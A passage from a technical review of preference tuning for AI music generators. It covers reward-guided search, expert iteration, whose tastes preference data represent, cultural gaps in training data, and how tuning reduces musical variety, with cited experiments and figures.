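All three measures improved on TangoFlux. On Stable Audio Open Small, the reward rose by 0.245, but the other two measures worsened. Kim and colleagues describe this as reward exploitation and suggest that the results differ because of how much each generator could still improve.

That explanation is plausible. TangoFlux mainly generates everyday sounds, and its average reward before the search was close to the −1.05 that TuneJury gives to silence. Almost any change that made its output more like music would improve all three measures. Even after the search, its output was further from the real recordings than Stable Audio Open Small's.

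The evidence of exploitation on Stable Audio Open Small is weak. The test used only 30 prompts, and the CLAP score fell by just 0.007. Kim and colleagues also warn that the direction of the MAD change depends on the version of the sampling software, so a different version might show the music moving closer to the real recordings.

Memory limited the experiment to 30 prompts. The current version of the software needs more than 24 gigabytes for the full set, even with checkpointing at every step. Kim and colleagues left out AudioLDM 2 because a gradient through its 50 steps wouldn't fit in memory either.

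Nobody ran a listening test on the clips from before and after the search, so we don't know whether the higher reward made either generator's music more enjoyable.

### Retraining with the same reward

For comparison, Kim and colleagues also used TuneJury to retrain a generator by expert iteration. FluxAudio-S, a small flow-matching model with 120 million parameters, generated nine clips for each of 100 prompts. They kept the 90 clips with the highest rewards and trained the generator on those alone for 5,000 steps. The table shows the change from the original generator at three learning rates, which set the size of each training update:

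| Learning rate | Reward | MAD | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | +0.166 | +0.293 | +0.019 |
| 0.000005 | +0.369 | +0.284 | +0.027 |
| 0.00001 | +0.416 | +0.669 | +0.023 |

Higher learning rates gave larger rewards, but the highest also caused much more drift from the real recordings. The middle setting was the best compromise because its reward gain was more than twice that of the lowest setting, with about the same drift.

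Repeating the process made the results worse. At the lowest learning rate, the average reward rose from −0.262 to −0.096 in the first round, then fell to −0.222 in the second and −0.427 in the third, and the drift grew each round.

The reward itself fell during this collapse, so this isn't ordinary reward over-optimization. With 16 clips per training step, the generator trained on each of its 90 selected clips almost 900 times per round, so it may have overfitted to a small set of its own output. The test prompts were also the training prompts, so even the first round's gain may not carry over to new prompts.

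### Is drift a sign of a real preference signal?

Kim and colleagues argue that this drift is independent evidence that TuneJury measures real preferences. They say that if its scores were random noise, or just another version of MAD or the CLAP score, the reward wouldn't rise so consistently while the distance from real music grew.

The argument rules out few other explanations. Suppose we replaced TuneJury with a program that scores a clip by its tempo. Expert iteration would select the fastest clips, and the generator would learn to play faster. The score would rise, and so would MAD, because the music would move away from a reference set with ordinary tempos. Yet tempo barely predicts whether people like a piece. Any consistent property of the audio could produce the same pattern, so the rising reward shows only that TuneJury responds to something a generator can learn.

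The reward may not have caused the drift. Training for thousands of steps on 90 generated clips could move a generator away from real music no matter how the clips were chosen. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by training a version on 90 random clips, but they didn't.

The pattern also isn't consistent across the experiments. TangoFlux moved closer to the real recordings as its reward rose, and in the best-of-N sweep all four generators had a lower MAD at N = 32 than at N = 1. TuneJury's accuracy on people's recorded choices is much better evidence that it measures preference. Finding out whether optimizing it helps would require listeners to compare the generators before and after training.

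### Making the reward an input

Developers can also give the reward to the generator as an input, so that users can ask for a high score. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* describes a system that uses this method, entered in a text-to-music challenge at ICME 2026, a multimedia conference. The method does require training, and the system's developers trained FluxAudio-S from scratch on about 535,000 ten-second clips, each labelled with its TuneJury score. Users can then request a different score without further training.

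A small network turns the score into a vector, which the generator adds to its representation of the audio. For a tenth of the training examples, the developers hide the score so that the generator also learns to work without one. During generation, classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt and the score together:

v̂ = v(∅, ∅) + w · (v(c, s) − v(∅, ∅))

Here v is the predicted velocity, c is the prompt, s is the requested score, ∅ marks a missing input and w sets the strength. If the velocity at some point is 1.0 without the inputs and 1.2 with them, then w = 4 gives 1.0 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The developers used w = 4 and requested a score of 5, although the highest score in their training data was 2.76.

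After the first stage of training, raising the requested score from 0 to 2, within the usual range, increased the average reward of the output from 0.16 to 0.47. Beyond 3, the reward no longer tracked the requested score, and FAD worsened.

In the final model, after expert iteration and the short DPO-style pass, the requested score had almost no effect on the reward. The average reward was 0.54 with a requested score of 0, and it varied by less than 0.05 across requests from 0 to 6. The later training had made the model produce high-reward music by default, so requesting a higher score added little.

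An earlier training run led to reward hacking. The developers had scored the full recordings, including vocals, and TuneJury's scores partly reflected whether vocals were present, so the generator learned to add vocal-like sounds to instrumental music. Its FAD was 0.515, compared with 0.337 for a version trained with scores for the instrumental part only.

The entry also casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' view that drift is inherent in optimizing a reward like TuneJury. Expert iteration raised the entry's average reward from 0.03 to 0.52, and FAD improved from 0.468 to 0.432. The developers first trained on the selected clips mixed into the original training data, then briefly on the selected clips alone, which may have limited the drift. But they measured distance with FAD instead of MAD. The selected clips also made up less than 0.1% of the mixture, so some of the improvement may come from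 the additional ordinary training. They report no listening test.

### What do the methods cost?

| Method | One-off cost | Cost per clip | Did listeners confirm the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with CMI-RM | None | 3 or 10 generations | Partly, for MusicGen small |
| Best-of-N with TuneJury | None | Up to 32 generations | Not tested |
| DITTO search with TuneJury | None | Roughly 15 to 20 generations | Not tested |
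| DITTO-2 | 32 GPU-hours | Less than the clip's duration | Automatic metrics used |
| Expert iteration with TuneJury | 900 generations and 5,000 training steps | 1 generation | Not tested |
| Reward as an input | About 40 GPU-hours for the whole entry | 0.5 to 0.8 seconds for a 10-second clip | Not tested |

The figure for the DITTO search is an estimate. Calculating a gradient usually takes about twice as long as running the network forwards, so each of the five rounds takes about as long as generating three ordinary clips, or four with checkpointing.

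For a similar amount of computing, a developer could generate 16 clips and keep the best. In the TuneJury sweep, this raised the reward by 0.87 to 1.82, depending on the generator, while the search raised it by 1.56 on TangoFlux and 0.245 on Stable Audio Open Small. Kim and colleagues didn't try both methods on the same generator, so we can't tell which raises the reward more for the same computing time. Selection is easier to speed up because several processors can generate clips at once, while each round of the search can't start until the previous one finishes.

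## Whose taste do the preference data record?

The preference data mostly record the taste of people whom developers could easily reach: visitors to AI websites, paid online workers, and musicians or other experts. We know little about where these people live or how old they are. They disagree about music, but we can rarely tell from the published data whether this is because they answer inconsistently, have different personal tastes, or belong to groups with different tastes.

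### Who supplied the labels?

The last column gives the average number of judgments per person where we can work it out:

| Dataset | Who judged | What we know about them | Judgments per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicRL | Users of Google's AI Test Kitchen | They chose to try an experimental website | – |
| Music Arena | Visitors to a public website | Probably skewed towards US users and AI enthusiasts | – |
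| MusicPrefs | Amazon Mechanical Turk workers | The marketplace has a worldwide workforce | – |
| AIME | Survey participants | There were about 2,500 of them | 6 |
| CMI-Pref | 31 annotators | The researchers call them experts | 130 |
| SongEval | 16 raters | All had formal musical training | 600 songs |
| Audiobox Aesthetics | 158 raters from an outside company | They agreed with experts about production | 1,800 clips |
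| StepAudio 3 Music | Experts who ranked songs for the developers | The developers call them music experts | – |

No single rater has much influence on the AIME data, but each SongEval rater scored about a quarter of the songs. The predictor trained on SongEval was still among the best at matching Music Arena votes, so the taste of SongEval's 16 trained musicians overlaps considerably with that of Music Arena's voters. Part of the overlap may come from faults that almost anyone would dislike.

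Country and age are the biggest gaps. Cideron and colleagues give neither for MusicRL's users, although they warn about population differences between users and paid raters. The table's description of Music Arena's visitors is based on whom Kim and colleagues expected when they launched the site, not on a survey. Their published example of a vote contains nothing about the listener except a scrambled identifier. Ma and colleagues explain in detail how CMI-Pref's annotators should judge a clip, but they don't specify in their annotation protocol what made the annotators experts.

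Reporting participants' expertise and roles isn't difficult. *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026), a study of musical similarity, reports both for its 83 participants. They included 22 expert professionals and 31 trained practitioners, and only one person gave "listener" as their role, so readers can see that the panel doesn't represent the general public.

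### Noise or taste?

When two people choose different clips, one of them may have answered carelessly, or they may like different music. In CMI-Pref, at least two annotators judged 492 of the pairs. They agreed 72.4% of the time on musicality and 69.1% on which clip followed the prompt better. Ma and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), which was 0.447 for musicality and 0.382 for following the prompt.

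These figures don't show whether listeners disagree because their tastes differ or because they make mistakes. Suppose every listener has a favourite in each pair but picks the other clip by mistake 10% of the time, and 80% of listeners share the same favourite. Two listeners then agree about 62% of the time. They would also agree about 62% of the time if everyone had the same favourite but picked the other clip by mistake 26% of the time.

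Researchers can tell these cases apart only by asking the same person about the same pair again. A listener's two answers would match 82% of the time in the first case but only 62% in the second. Music Arena doesn't provide this test, because its visitors hear new clips each time.

*Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people judged how similar pieces of music were. When obvious cues such as genre were unavailable, people agreed less with each other and with their own earlier answers, though they still agreed with themselves more than with others. So both noise and individual differences affect judgments, at least of similarity. Comparisons for preference tuning may be similarly hard, because two clips from the same prompt often share a genre.

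The other study concerns the balance between predictable and surprising music. The balance people enjoyed most varied substantially from person to person and was moderately stable over time. Neither musical training nor self-reported exposure to jazz explained the differences. Some differences in taste therefore seem to be real and lasting, but a developer couldn't predict them by asking about musical training.

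### Sixty votes to forty

A reward model trained on pooled votes ignores all of this. Suppose 60% of the votes favour clip A and 40% favour clip B. The model learns a margin of 0.405 and applies it to everyone, but two very different audiences could have produced those votes:

| | Split audience | Mildly inclined audience |
|---|---|---|
| How listeners choose | 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | Everyone chooses A 60% of the time |
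| Margin the reward model learns | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Two listeners agree | 52% | 52% |
| One listener gives the same answer twice | 100% | 52% |
| Listeners get the clip they would choose if everyone gets A | 60% | 60% |
| The same if each listener gets their own usual favourite | 100% | 60% |

A personal reward model would be very useful for the split audience and useless for the mildly inclined one. The pooled votes don't tell a developer which audience they have, and neither does the agreement between listeners. Developers would need repeated votes, or would need to know something about the voters that predicts their choices. (The next section covers how optimization can amplify a pooled preference like this one.)

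Pooling votes can hide a difference between groups. If 80% of musicians prefer A, 80% of non-musicians prefer B, and the two groups cast equal numbers of votes, the pooled votes are tied. Two musicians would agree 68% of the time, but a musician and a non-musician only 32%. Researchers can find this difference only if they record each voter's group.

### Do experts judge generated music differently?

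Musically experienced listeners are better at recognizing generated music, but it is less clear that they like different clips from other listeners. *A Comprehensive Survey for Evaluation Methodologies of AI-Generated Music* (2023) describes a test in which 117 people tried to tell human compositions from the output of five models. The researchers divided the participants into three groups by experience of classical music, and those with more experience were right more often.

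*Music Generation with Temporal Structure Augmentation* (2020) reports a similar result. Professional musicians, enthusiasts and people who played an instrument or knew music theory could easily distinguish generated pieces from human ones, while casual listeners could not. But the rating scale ran from "human/pleasant" to "computer generated/poor", so readers cannot separate what listeners recognized from what they liked. For a further comparison, the researchers used only the answers from the musically knowledgeable groups, which made up 37.5% of the listeners.

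The listening test for SymphonyGen, the orchestral generator from the section on music theory, comes closer to measuring preference. SymphonyGen's lead over the next-best generator was large among listeners without a musical background but small among musically educated ones. The educated listeners may have noticed weaknesses that the others missed, but there were too few of them to be sure.

Small expert groups are a common problem. In *MuSpike* (2025), 76 people rated pieces without knowing whether a person or a program had composed them. Forty-eight had no musical training, 15 were amateur musicians and 13 were experts. If individual listeners' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the margin of error on the difference between the experts and the untrained listeners would be about 0.4 points, so a test of this size could reliably detect only a large disagreement.

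Listeners' experience with AI may affect their ratings more than their experience with music. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) found no significant main effect of general music experience on the emotions people reported, but participants who described their earlier experience with generative music as excellent gave significantly higher scores. The paper suggests that they may have heard what they expected to hear, though it says this needs further study.

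If Music Arena's visitors are AI enthusiasts, their general enthusiasm for AI would raise their ratings of both clips, so it should largely cancel out when they choose between them. It could still affect how often they vote "both are bad", and it would directly affect a mean opinion score.

### What do cross-cultural experiments show?

The best-known experiments concern consonance, the pleasant quality that Western listeners tend to hear in certain combinations of notes. In *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (2016), McDermott, Schultz and colleagues tested the Tsimane', an Amazonian people in Bolivia with little exposure to Western music. The Tsimane' rated consonance and dissonance as equally pleasant, in both chords and vocal harmonies. People in a Bolivian town and city preferred consonance, though less strongly than people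 in the United States.

The Tsimane' could discriminate between the sounds about as well as Western listeners, and they reacted similarly to familiar sounds and to acoustic roughness, the harsh beating between close frequencies. Their ratings therefore did not simply reflect an inability to hear the difference or an unwillingness to use the scale. McDermott and colleagues concluded that exposure to musical harmony probably creates the preference for consonance.

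*The Nature and Nurture of Musical Consonance* (2017), a reply by Bowling, Hoeschele and colleagues, objects to treating biology and culture as alternatives. A biological tendency can require experience to develop, so its absence in one society doesn't prove that biology plays no part.

A later experiment supports a mixture of the two. In *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations of musical intervals*, McPherson, Dolan and colleagues (2020) asked Tsimane' and Western listeners whether they heard one sound or two. Both groups were more likely to mistake two notes for one when the notes' frequencies had a simple ratio, as in consonant intervals. But the Tsimane' didn't find those intervals more pleasant, which suggests that people can hear notes in a similar way and still differ in which ones they prefer.

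These experiments show that a preference that seems natural to many listeners can be absent elsewhere, which is a good reason not to treat votes from one country as universal. But they used isolated sounds and tested a society chosen for its limited contact with Western music, while most people who use a music generator have heard Western pop. The experiments don't show whether listeners in Lagos, Jakarta and Chicago would choose different versions of the same generated pop song.

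Cideron and colleagues cite *Cross-cultural perspectives on music and musicality* (2015), a review by Trehub, Becker and Morley, to support their claim that culture can affect preferences. The review compares musical forms and activities across cultures, including what people use music for and how they think about it. It gives good reasons to expect tastes to differ, but it doesn't measure how often people from different countries would disagree about which of two recordings is better.

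### Recordings, encoders and votes

Training data, automatic scoring and human votes can each cause a generator to serve a musical tradition poorly. Maqam, for example, is a system of melodic modes in Middle Eastern music that uses intervals smaller than a Western semitone. If the training recordings include almost no maqam, the generator may never produce those intervals. If the text-audio encoder scores any oud tune as a match for "maqam", outputs with the right intervals won't score higher. And if most voters grew up with Western tuning, they may prefer outputs without those intervals.

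The difference matters because the remedies differ. Preference tuning mainly changes how often a generator produces clips it could already make, so votes from Middle Eastern listeners can't replace recordings the generator never learned from.

We have the most evidence about recordings. In *Missing Melodies*, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024) examined 152 papers that introduced music datasets, which together contain more than a million hours of music. About 86% of the hours came from the Global North and 14.6% from the Global South. Pop made up 20.7% of the hours, rock 17% and classical music 13.5%. Folk music, where most papers would put a style like Kenyan folk, made up about 2%.

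The northern share includes East Asian music as well as Western music, because the southern regions in this count are South Asia, the Middle East, Central Asia, Oceania, Latin America and Africa. The count covers datasets from research papers, but not the private collections of companies such as Suno. Research on generators is similarly concentrated. Of the 244 music-generation papers that Mehta and colleagues examined, 94 covered classical music and only 7 covered folk.

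They argue that this affects the output. A generator asked for an Indian raga may produce something like a Western pop melody on a sitar, and Suno may round the small intervals of a maqam to the nearest Western notes. They provide audio examples, but these don't show how often this happens, and Suno has released several generations of models since then.

In *Music for All* (Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers ran a more direct test by fine-tuning MusicGen and Mustango, another open generator, on small collections of Hindustani classical music and Turkish makam, a tradition related to maqam. The results were promising but showed that it is hard to adapt a generator to another tradition with little data. The researchers tested only the effect of additional recordings, so the results don't show what votes from Indian or Turkish listeners would have added.

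The evidence about encoders is indirect. Ma and colleagues report that CMI-RM is more accurate at scoring how well a clip follows its prompt when the prompt is in English than when it is in a language with little training data. The MuQ-MuLan encoders it uses may be weaker in other languages, but the gap could also come from CMI-RM's own preference data, in which most prompts are in English.

CMI-RM also tends to give higher musicality scores to classical, jazz and pop than to electronic or experimental music. Its accuracy on pairs from the lower-scoring genres is still close to average. A constant bias against techno cancels out when both clips are techno. The bias matters when a prompt such as "upbeat workout music" allows either techno or jazz, because the jazz clip gets a higher score for its genre alone. We can't tell whether the bias comes from annotators' taste, from the encoders, or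 from generators that make worse electronic music.

We don't have a count for the votes like the one Mehta and colleagues made for recordings. Herremans and Roy argue that current evaluation methods mostly reflect recent Western rock, pop and electronic music, but the two don't measure the backgrounds of the people whose judgments those methods use.

The prompts in a listening test provide a rough substitute. Cideron and colleagues describe the 101 prompts they used to test MusicRL as a balanced range of genres. About 14 name Latin American or Caribbean styles, such as cumbia, samba and reggae. Six name Asian or Middle Eastern styles or instruments, and two of these mention a sitar. None names an African genre. With three ratings per prompt, the six Asian and Middle Eastern prompts provide only 18 of the 303 ratings in each comparison. A win rate based on 18 ratings has a margin of error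 of about 23 points, so tuning could have made the generator noticeably worse at these styles without the test detecting it.

### Would knowing the voters help?

Developers could report voters' backgrounds, train separate reward models for groups or individuals, or recruit panels in different regions. Reporting backgrounds takes the least work and would let developers correct an unbalanced pool.

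Suppose 90% of votes come from group X, which prefers clip A 80% of the time, and 10% come from group Y, which prefers A 20% of the time. The pooled share for A is 74%, which gives a margin of 1.05. If the two groups are equally common among the generator's users, A's true share is 50% and the margin should be zero. A developer who knows each voter's group can fix this by counting every vote from group Y nine times.

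The correction makes the result depend heavily on 100 people's votes, so the 1,000 weighted votes are only about as informative as 360 votes from a balanced pool. Weighting also produces a single compromise, which gives neither group the clip it prefers. To give each group its preferred clip, developers would need a separate reward model for each.

#### Personal reward models

Herremans and Roy describe personalization in music alignment as largely unexplored, but *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025) lists several music generators that infer a user's taste from listening histories, ratings or feedback during use.

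Personal reward models have had some success with text. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a personalized reward model with 8 billion parameters predicted an average of 65.2% of users' choices between written replies, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 70 billion parameters predicted 60.6%. This suggests that a small personal model can beat a much larger pooled one, but choices between melodies may be harder to predict than choices between pieces of advice.

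Hidaka and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn one listener's taste in music from rankings alone. In each round, the model proposes three changes to the current best piece and writes a new piece for each. The listener then ranks the three new pieces and the current one. Every five rounds, the model writes a description of what the listener seems to like and uses it in later rounds.

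The 16 "listeners" were computer programs, each with a fixed rule, such as favoring a tempo of 150 beats per minute or melodies that always rise. Each rule was tested with 30 starting pieces, for a total of 480 runs. Hidaka and colleagues measured how far the model closed the gap between the starting piece's score and a perfect score. If a piece starts at 20 out of 100 and the best result scores 60, the model has closed half the gap.

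After 20 rounds, learning from rankings had closed 51.8% of the gap on average. A simpler method, in which the same language model wrote 60 varied pieces without feedback and the program picked the best, closed 62.1%. Learning from rankings was significantly better for only 2 of the 16 rules, both with targets that were hard to reach by writing varied pieces.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the ranking method, because a real listener would have to compare 61 pieces to find the best one, instead of ranking four at a time. But the programs were also easier to work with than real listeners, because their preferences stayed fixed and were unaffected by fatigue. The written descriptions also captured those preferences poorly, and when the model used what it had learned to predict choices between unfamiliar pieces, it did little better than chance. Hidaka and colleagues attribute this partly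 to the language model's difficulty recognizing and describing musical features, so a stronger model might do better.

Audio-language models could process music without reading it as text. *MusicTwins* (2026) is about training such models to listen like a particular person. It notes that an earlier system, VocalCritic, wrote reviews of singing in a given critic's style, but its developers didn't test whether it stayed faithful to a specific person across different music. That test is essential because a model can sound like a particular jazz critic and still choose clips that the critic wouldn't.

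#### Regional panels

Regional panels remain a proposal. Herremans and Roy call for large, open preference datasets that cover many cultures, and for developers to work with ethnomusicologists. A more varied group of voters would make the data more representative, but pooling their votes would bring back the split-audience problem.

Developers could test whether separate panels are worth the cost by tuning two copies of one generator, each on votes from a different region, with the same prompts and the same number of votes. New listeners from both regions would then compare the copies. If listeners in each region preferred the copy tuned on their own region's votes, regional taste would matter in practice. If listeners in both regions preferred the same copy, the difference would more likely come from the quality of the votes.

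## Does preference tuning make generated music more alike?

Preference tuning can make generated music more alike. Researchers have seen this in a small piano model, in a live accompaniment system and, to a lesser degree, in one text-to-music diffusion model. The training objective gives good reason to expect the same in large song generators such as Suno, but we know of no published comparison of such a generator's variety before and after preference tuning.

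### Three kinds of variety

The complaint that generated music all sounds the same can mean three different things.

A generator may produce nearly the same clip every time it gets the same prompt, which matters to a user who asks for "upbeat workout music" five times and hopes for five options. It may also produce similar clips for different prompts, so that a lullaby and a film trailer share the same piano and chords. Finally, the music that all its users receive, taken together, may be alike, which depends partly on what they request. If nine in ten ask for lo-fi beats, most of the output will be lo-fi beats, however varied the generator is.

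Preference tuning can reduce variety among the outputs for one prompt while increasing the differences between outputs for different prompts. Suppose a generator produces jazz half the time and techno half the time, regardless of which one the prompt requests. After perfect tuning for text adherence, it always produces the requested genre. Each prompt now yields one genre instead of two, but the two prompts reliably yield different music, and every user is better off.

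### Counting distinct clips

A common measure is the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set. An encoder turns each of n clips into a vector, and a program fills an n × n table with the cosine similarities between them. It divides the table by n and calculates its eigenvalues, n numbers that add up to one and describe how evenly the clips spread over independent directions. Then

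Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

where λ_i are the eigenvalues. For two clips with a similarity of s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the clips have nothing in common, both are 0.5 and the score is 2. If the clips are identical, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the score is 1. A similarity of 0.5 gives 1.75, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1.22.

The score counts every difference the encoder picks up, including bad ones, so a clip that breaks down into static raises it. The score also depends on which clips go into the set. With one clip per prompt, it measures variety across prompts, so it would not change if the generator repeated the same clip whenever it got the same prompt.

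### How a reward narrows the output

The ideal tuned generator from the first section multiplies the probability of each clip by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. When we compare two styles, A and B, the rescaling cancels:

odds of A after tuning = odds before tuning × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose the two styles are equally likely at first and A's reward is 0.405 higher, the margin a reward model learns when 60% of votes favour A. The last column gives the Vendi score, treating clips in the same style as identical and the two styles as unrelated:

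| β | Share of output in style A | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.85 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.09 |

*Diverse Preference Optimization*, a 2025 paper on language models, uses the same formula to argue that a lower β means less diversity. Repeated rounds have the same effect as a lower β if the developer makes the tuned generator the new reference model after each round, as in TangoFlux, because each round multiplies the odds again. Five ideal rounds at β = 1 give the same 88% as one round at β = 0.2.

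The KL penalty does little to preserve the less popular style. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that, in language models, it penalizes outputs that the reference model would rarely produce, but not the loss of good outputs that the reference model did produce. In the example, dropping style B altogether adds a penalty of only β × log 2, or 0.028 at β = 0.04, while the average reward rises by 0.20. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the tuned one, would be infinite if B disappeared.

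Real training can narrow the output further than the formula implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. When β is small, such a network may do best on the training objective by concentrating on a few high-reward outputs, even though the ideal distribution is more varied.

The same mechanism can reduce variety across prompts if the reward has a constant bias. For example, CMI-RM's bias towards jazz over electronic music could make the outputs for many open-ended prompts more alike.

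### SMART: a piano model and an enjoyment score

*SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) tested this on a small model that writes piano music as MIDI. In each of 200 training steps, the model received eight prompts, each little more than a random tempo and time signature, and wrote eight pieces for each prompt. A synthesizer played the pieces with samples of a Yamaha grand piano. Audiobox Aesthetics then predicted how much people would enjoy ten seconds of each piece, and GRPO updated the model using these scores, with a β of 0.04. The run took 50 minutes on one graphics card.

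The reward depended on the piano sound as well as the notes. When Jonason and colleagues played ten pieces from the training data with five sets of piano samples, average predicted enjoyment ranged from 5.3 to 6.6. The model couldn't change the piano sound during training, but it could learn which notes scored well with that sound.

They then compared 1,000 pieces generated before tuning with 1,000 generated after. Some of the earlier pieces had very few notes, whereas the later ones clustered around 70 notes. More notes sounded at once, and empty beats almost disappeared. The tuned model also used more low notes, a wider range of pitches, and softer playing with more variation in loudness. Individual pieces became richer in some ways, but the number of notes varied less from piece to piece.

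Fourteen people from a university computer science department rated excerpts for enjoyment from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had made them. Jonason and colleagues removed eight ratings for prompts where the untuned model had produced silence, leaving 399. The untuned model's average rating was about 4.1, and the tuned model's was 1.22 points higher, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 1.83. This interval may be too narrow, because the statistical model in the published table accounts for differences between listeners but not between excerpts. Listeners also differed in how much they preferred the tuned model. By the fitted estimates, about 8% of similar listeners would like it no more than the untuned one.

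The tuned model's pieces often scored higher on predicted enjoyment than recordings by well-known pianists. Ashkenazy playing a Chopin waltz scored 7.60, Keith Jarrett 7.12 and Hiromi Uehara 6.27. Jonason and colleagues see this as a sign of the predictor's limits. Their listening test supports this interpretation, since people gave the tuned model only about 5.3 out of 10.

Next, they trained for 1,000 steps instead of 200, first with the same KL penalty and then with none. Predicted enjoyment kept rising. To check variety, they averaged the notes at each moment across 1,000 pieces. If the pieces share notes and rhythms, the average shows a pattern instead of a blur. The patterns became clearer with longer training and were clearest without the penalty.

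This is good evidence of a large loss of diversity, but we don't know how large, because Jonason and colleagues didn't calculate a diversity score or play these versions to listeners.

### Live accompaniment: the same two chords

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of diversity in a model that adds chords to a melody as a person plays it. The model must choose each chord without knowing the next note. The researchers first trained it to imitate pairs of melodies and chords, then used reinforcement learning so that it could practise recovering from its own mistakes.

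The main reward came from networks trained to recognize which chords belong with which melody. A rule also penalized playing the same chord more than four times in a row. The generator learned to earn a high reward by playing it safe with a few simple chords that fit almost any melody. The rule couldn't prevent this because alternating between two chords never breaks it.

#### A second network that looks for fakes

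To restore variety, Wu and colleagues added a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability D that a chord sequence comes from real music. The generator receives an extra reward of

−log(1 − D)

which is 0.11 when D is 10%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 2.30 when it is 90%.

The discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest output, so it can penalize overuse as well as bad chords. Suppose a progression makes up 1% of real music but 50% of the generator's output. If the discriminator sees equal amounts of both, its best estimate of the chance that the progression came from real music is 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%, and the reward is only 0.02. If the progression also made up 1% of the generator's output, the estimate would be 50% and the reward 0.69.

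A discriminator that improves too quickly gives the generator nothing to learn from, since every attempt gets a reward near zero. Wu and colleagues therefore updated the discriminator once for every five generator updates at first. After 200 steps, they updated it only when the generator was fooling it, which they judged by whether the generator's recent average reward exceeded 1 (a D of about 63%).

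#### Harmony and variety

The table gives harmony, meaning the share of moments at which the melody note belongs to the chord, and the Vendi score of the chord sequences. The last two columns are for melodies from a collection that none of the models had trained on:

| Training | Harmony | Vendi score | Harmony, new collection | Vendi score, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
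| PPO | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| PPO with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| GRPO | 0.459 | 16.9 | 0.443 | 7.0 |
| GRPO with discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 | 0.461 | 11.6 |
| Real music | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

Both reinforcement learning methods improved harmony and sharply reduced variety. The PPO run already had a KL penalty and a bonus for spreading probability over several chords, though both had small weights. Adding the discriminator restored most of the variety and slightly improved harmony. The PPO result was consistent over three training runs, where the Vendi score averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it.

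The Vendi score isn't fully independent, because its encoder came from one of the reward networks, but the musicians' reactions are consistent with it.

Twelve experienced musicians played with three anonymous systems: the imitation-only model, the version with PPO and a discriminator, and ReaLchords, an earlier system tuned with reinforcement learning but without a discriminator. They played a set melody, improvised through a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. The version with the discriminator had the highest average rating for how well the harmony matched, how quickly it adapted and how much control the musicians felt they had. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords."

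During these sessions, the Vendi score was 9.8 for ReaLchords and 11.8 for the version with the discriminator, and harmony was almost the same. The discriminator may not account for the whole improvement in the user study, because Wu and colleagues had trained their copy of ReaLchords on only one of the three music collections. The musicians didn't play with the version that differed only in lacking the discriminator.

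### DRAGON: rewarding a whole set

Most preference tuning uses rewards that score one clip at a time, so they can't penalize a generator for making the same clip a hundred times. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can use a score for an entire set of clips, such as the Vendi score or FAD.

It is hard to tell which clips improve a set's score. DRAGON generates two clips for each prompt and divides them into two sets, each with one clip per prompt. The higher-scoring set is the provisional winner. DRAGON then goes through the prompts one by one, swaps the two clips between the sets, and keeps the swap if it improves the winning set's score.

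For example, suppose the reward is the Vendi score and three prompts give these clips:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | Piano | Piano |
| Prompt 2 | Guitar | Piano |
| Prompt 3 | Piano | Drums |

If two clips count as identical when they feature the same instrument, both sets score 1.89. Swapping the third prompt's clips between the sets gives one set with piano, guitar and drums, which scores 3, and one with only piano, which scores 1. The drum clip becomes a winner because of the other clips in its set, even if nobody likes it better than the piano clip. The generator then trains on the winning and losing clips with a diffusion form of DPO or KTO.

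#### Closeness to a set of examples

Bai and colleagues used 20 different rewards to tune a diffusion model that makes 32-second instrumental clips. On average, the tuned model beat the original 81.45% of the time on the reward it was tuned for. This win rate is computed automatically, and for rewards that score single clips, it is the share of 2,185 test prompts on which the tuned model's clip scored higher.

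Many of the rewards measured closeness to an exemplar set, a collection of examples chosen to represent good music. One used the Fréchet audio distance (FAD) between short pieces of each generated clip and a collection of licensed instrumental recordings. With CLAP embeddings, the examples can also be text. A model tuned toward the captions of the licensed recordings won 78% of comparisons on a separate aesthetic predictor.

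The listening test covered two versions of the model. Twenty-one raters heard five-second excerpts from the tuned and original models, which gave 420 comparisons for each version:

| Reward | Wins on predicted aesthetics | Wins with listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor trained on 1,676 rated clips | 85.2% | 60.2% |
| FAD of each clip to the licensed recordings | 78.3% | 61.0% |

Both versions clearly beat the original model, and the second did so without any human ratings. Listeners liked the two versions about equally, even though the first scored higher on the aesthetic predictor, as Bai and colleagues had trained it to do. Five-second excerpts are long enough to judge the sound of a piece but not its structure, and a test of separate pairs can't show whether a model's clips resemble one another.

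#### What happened to variety?

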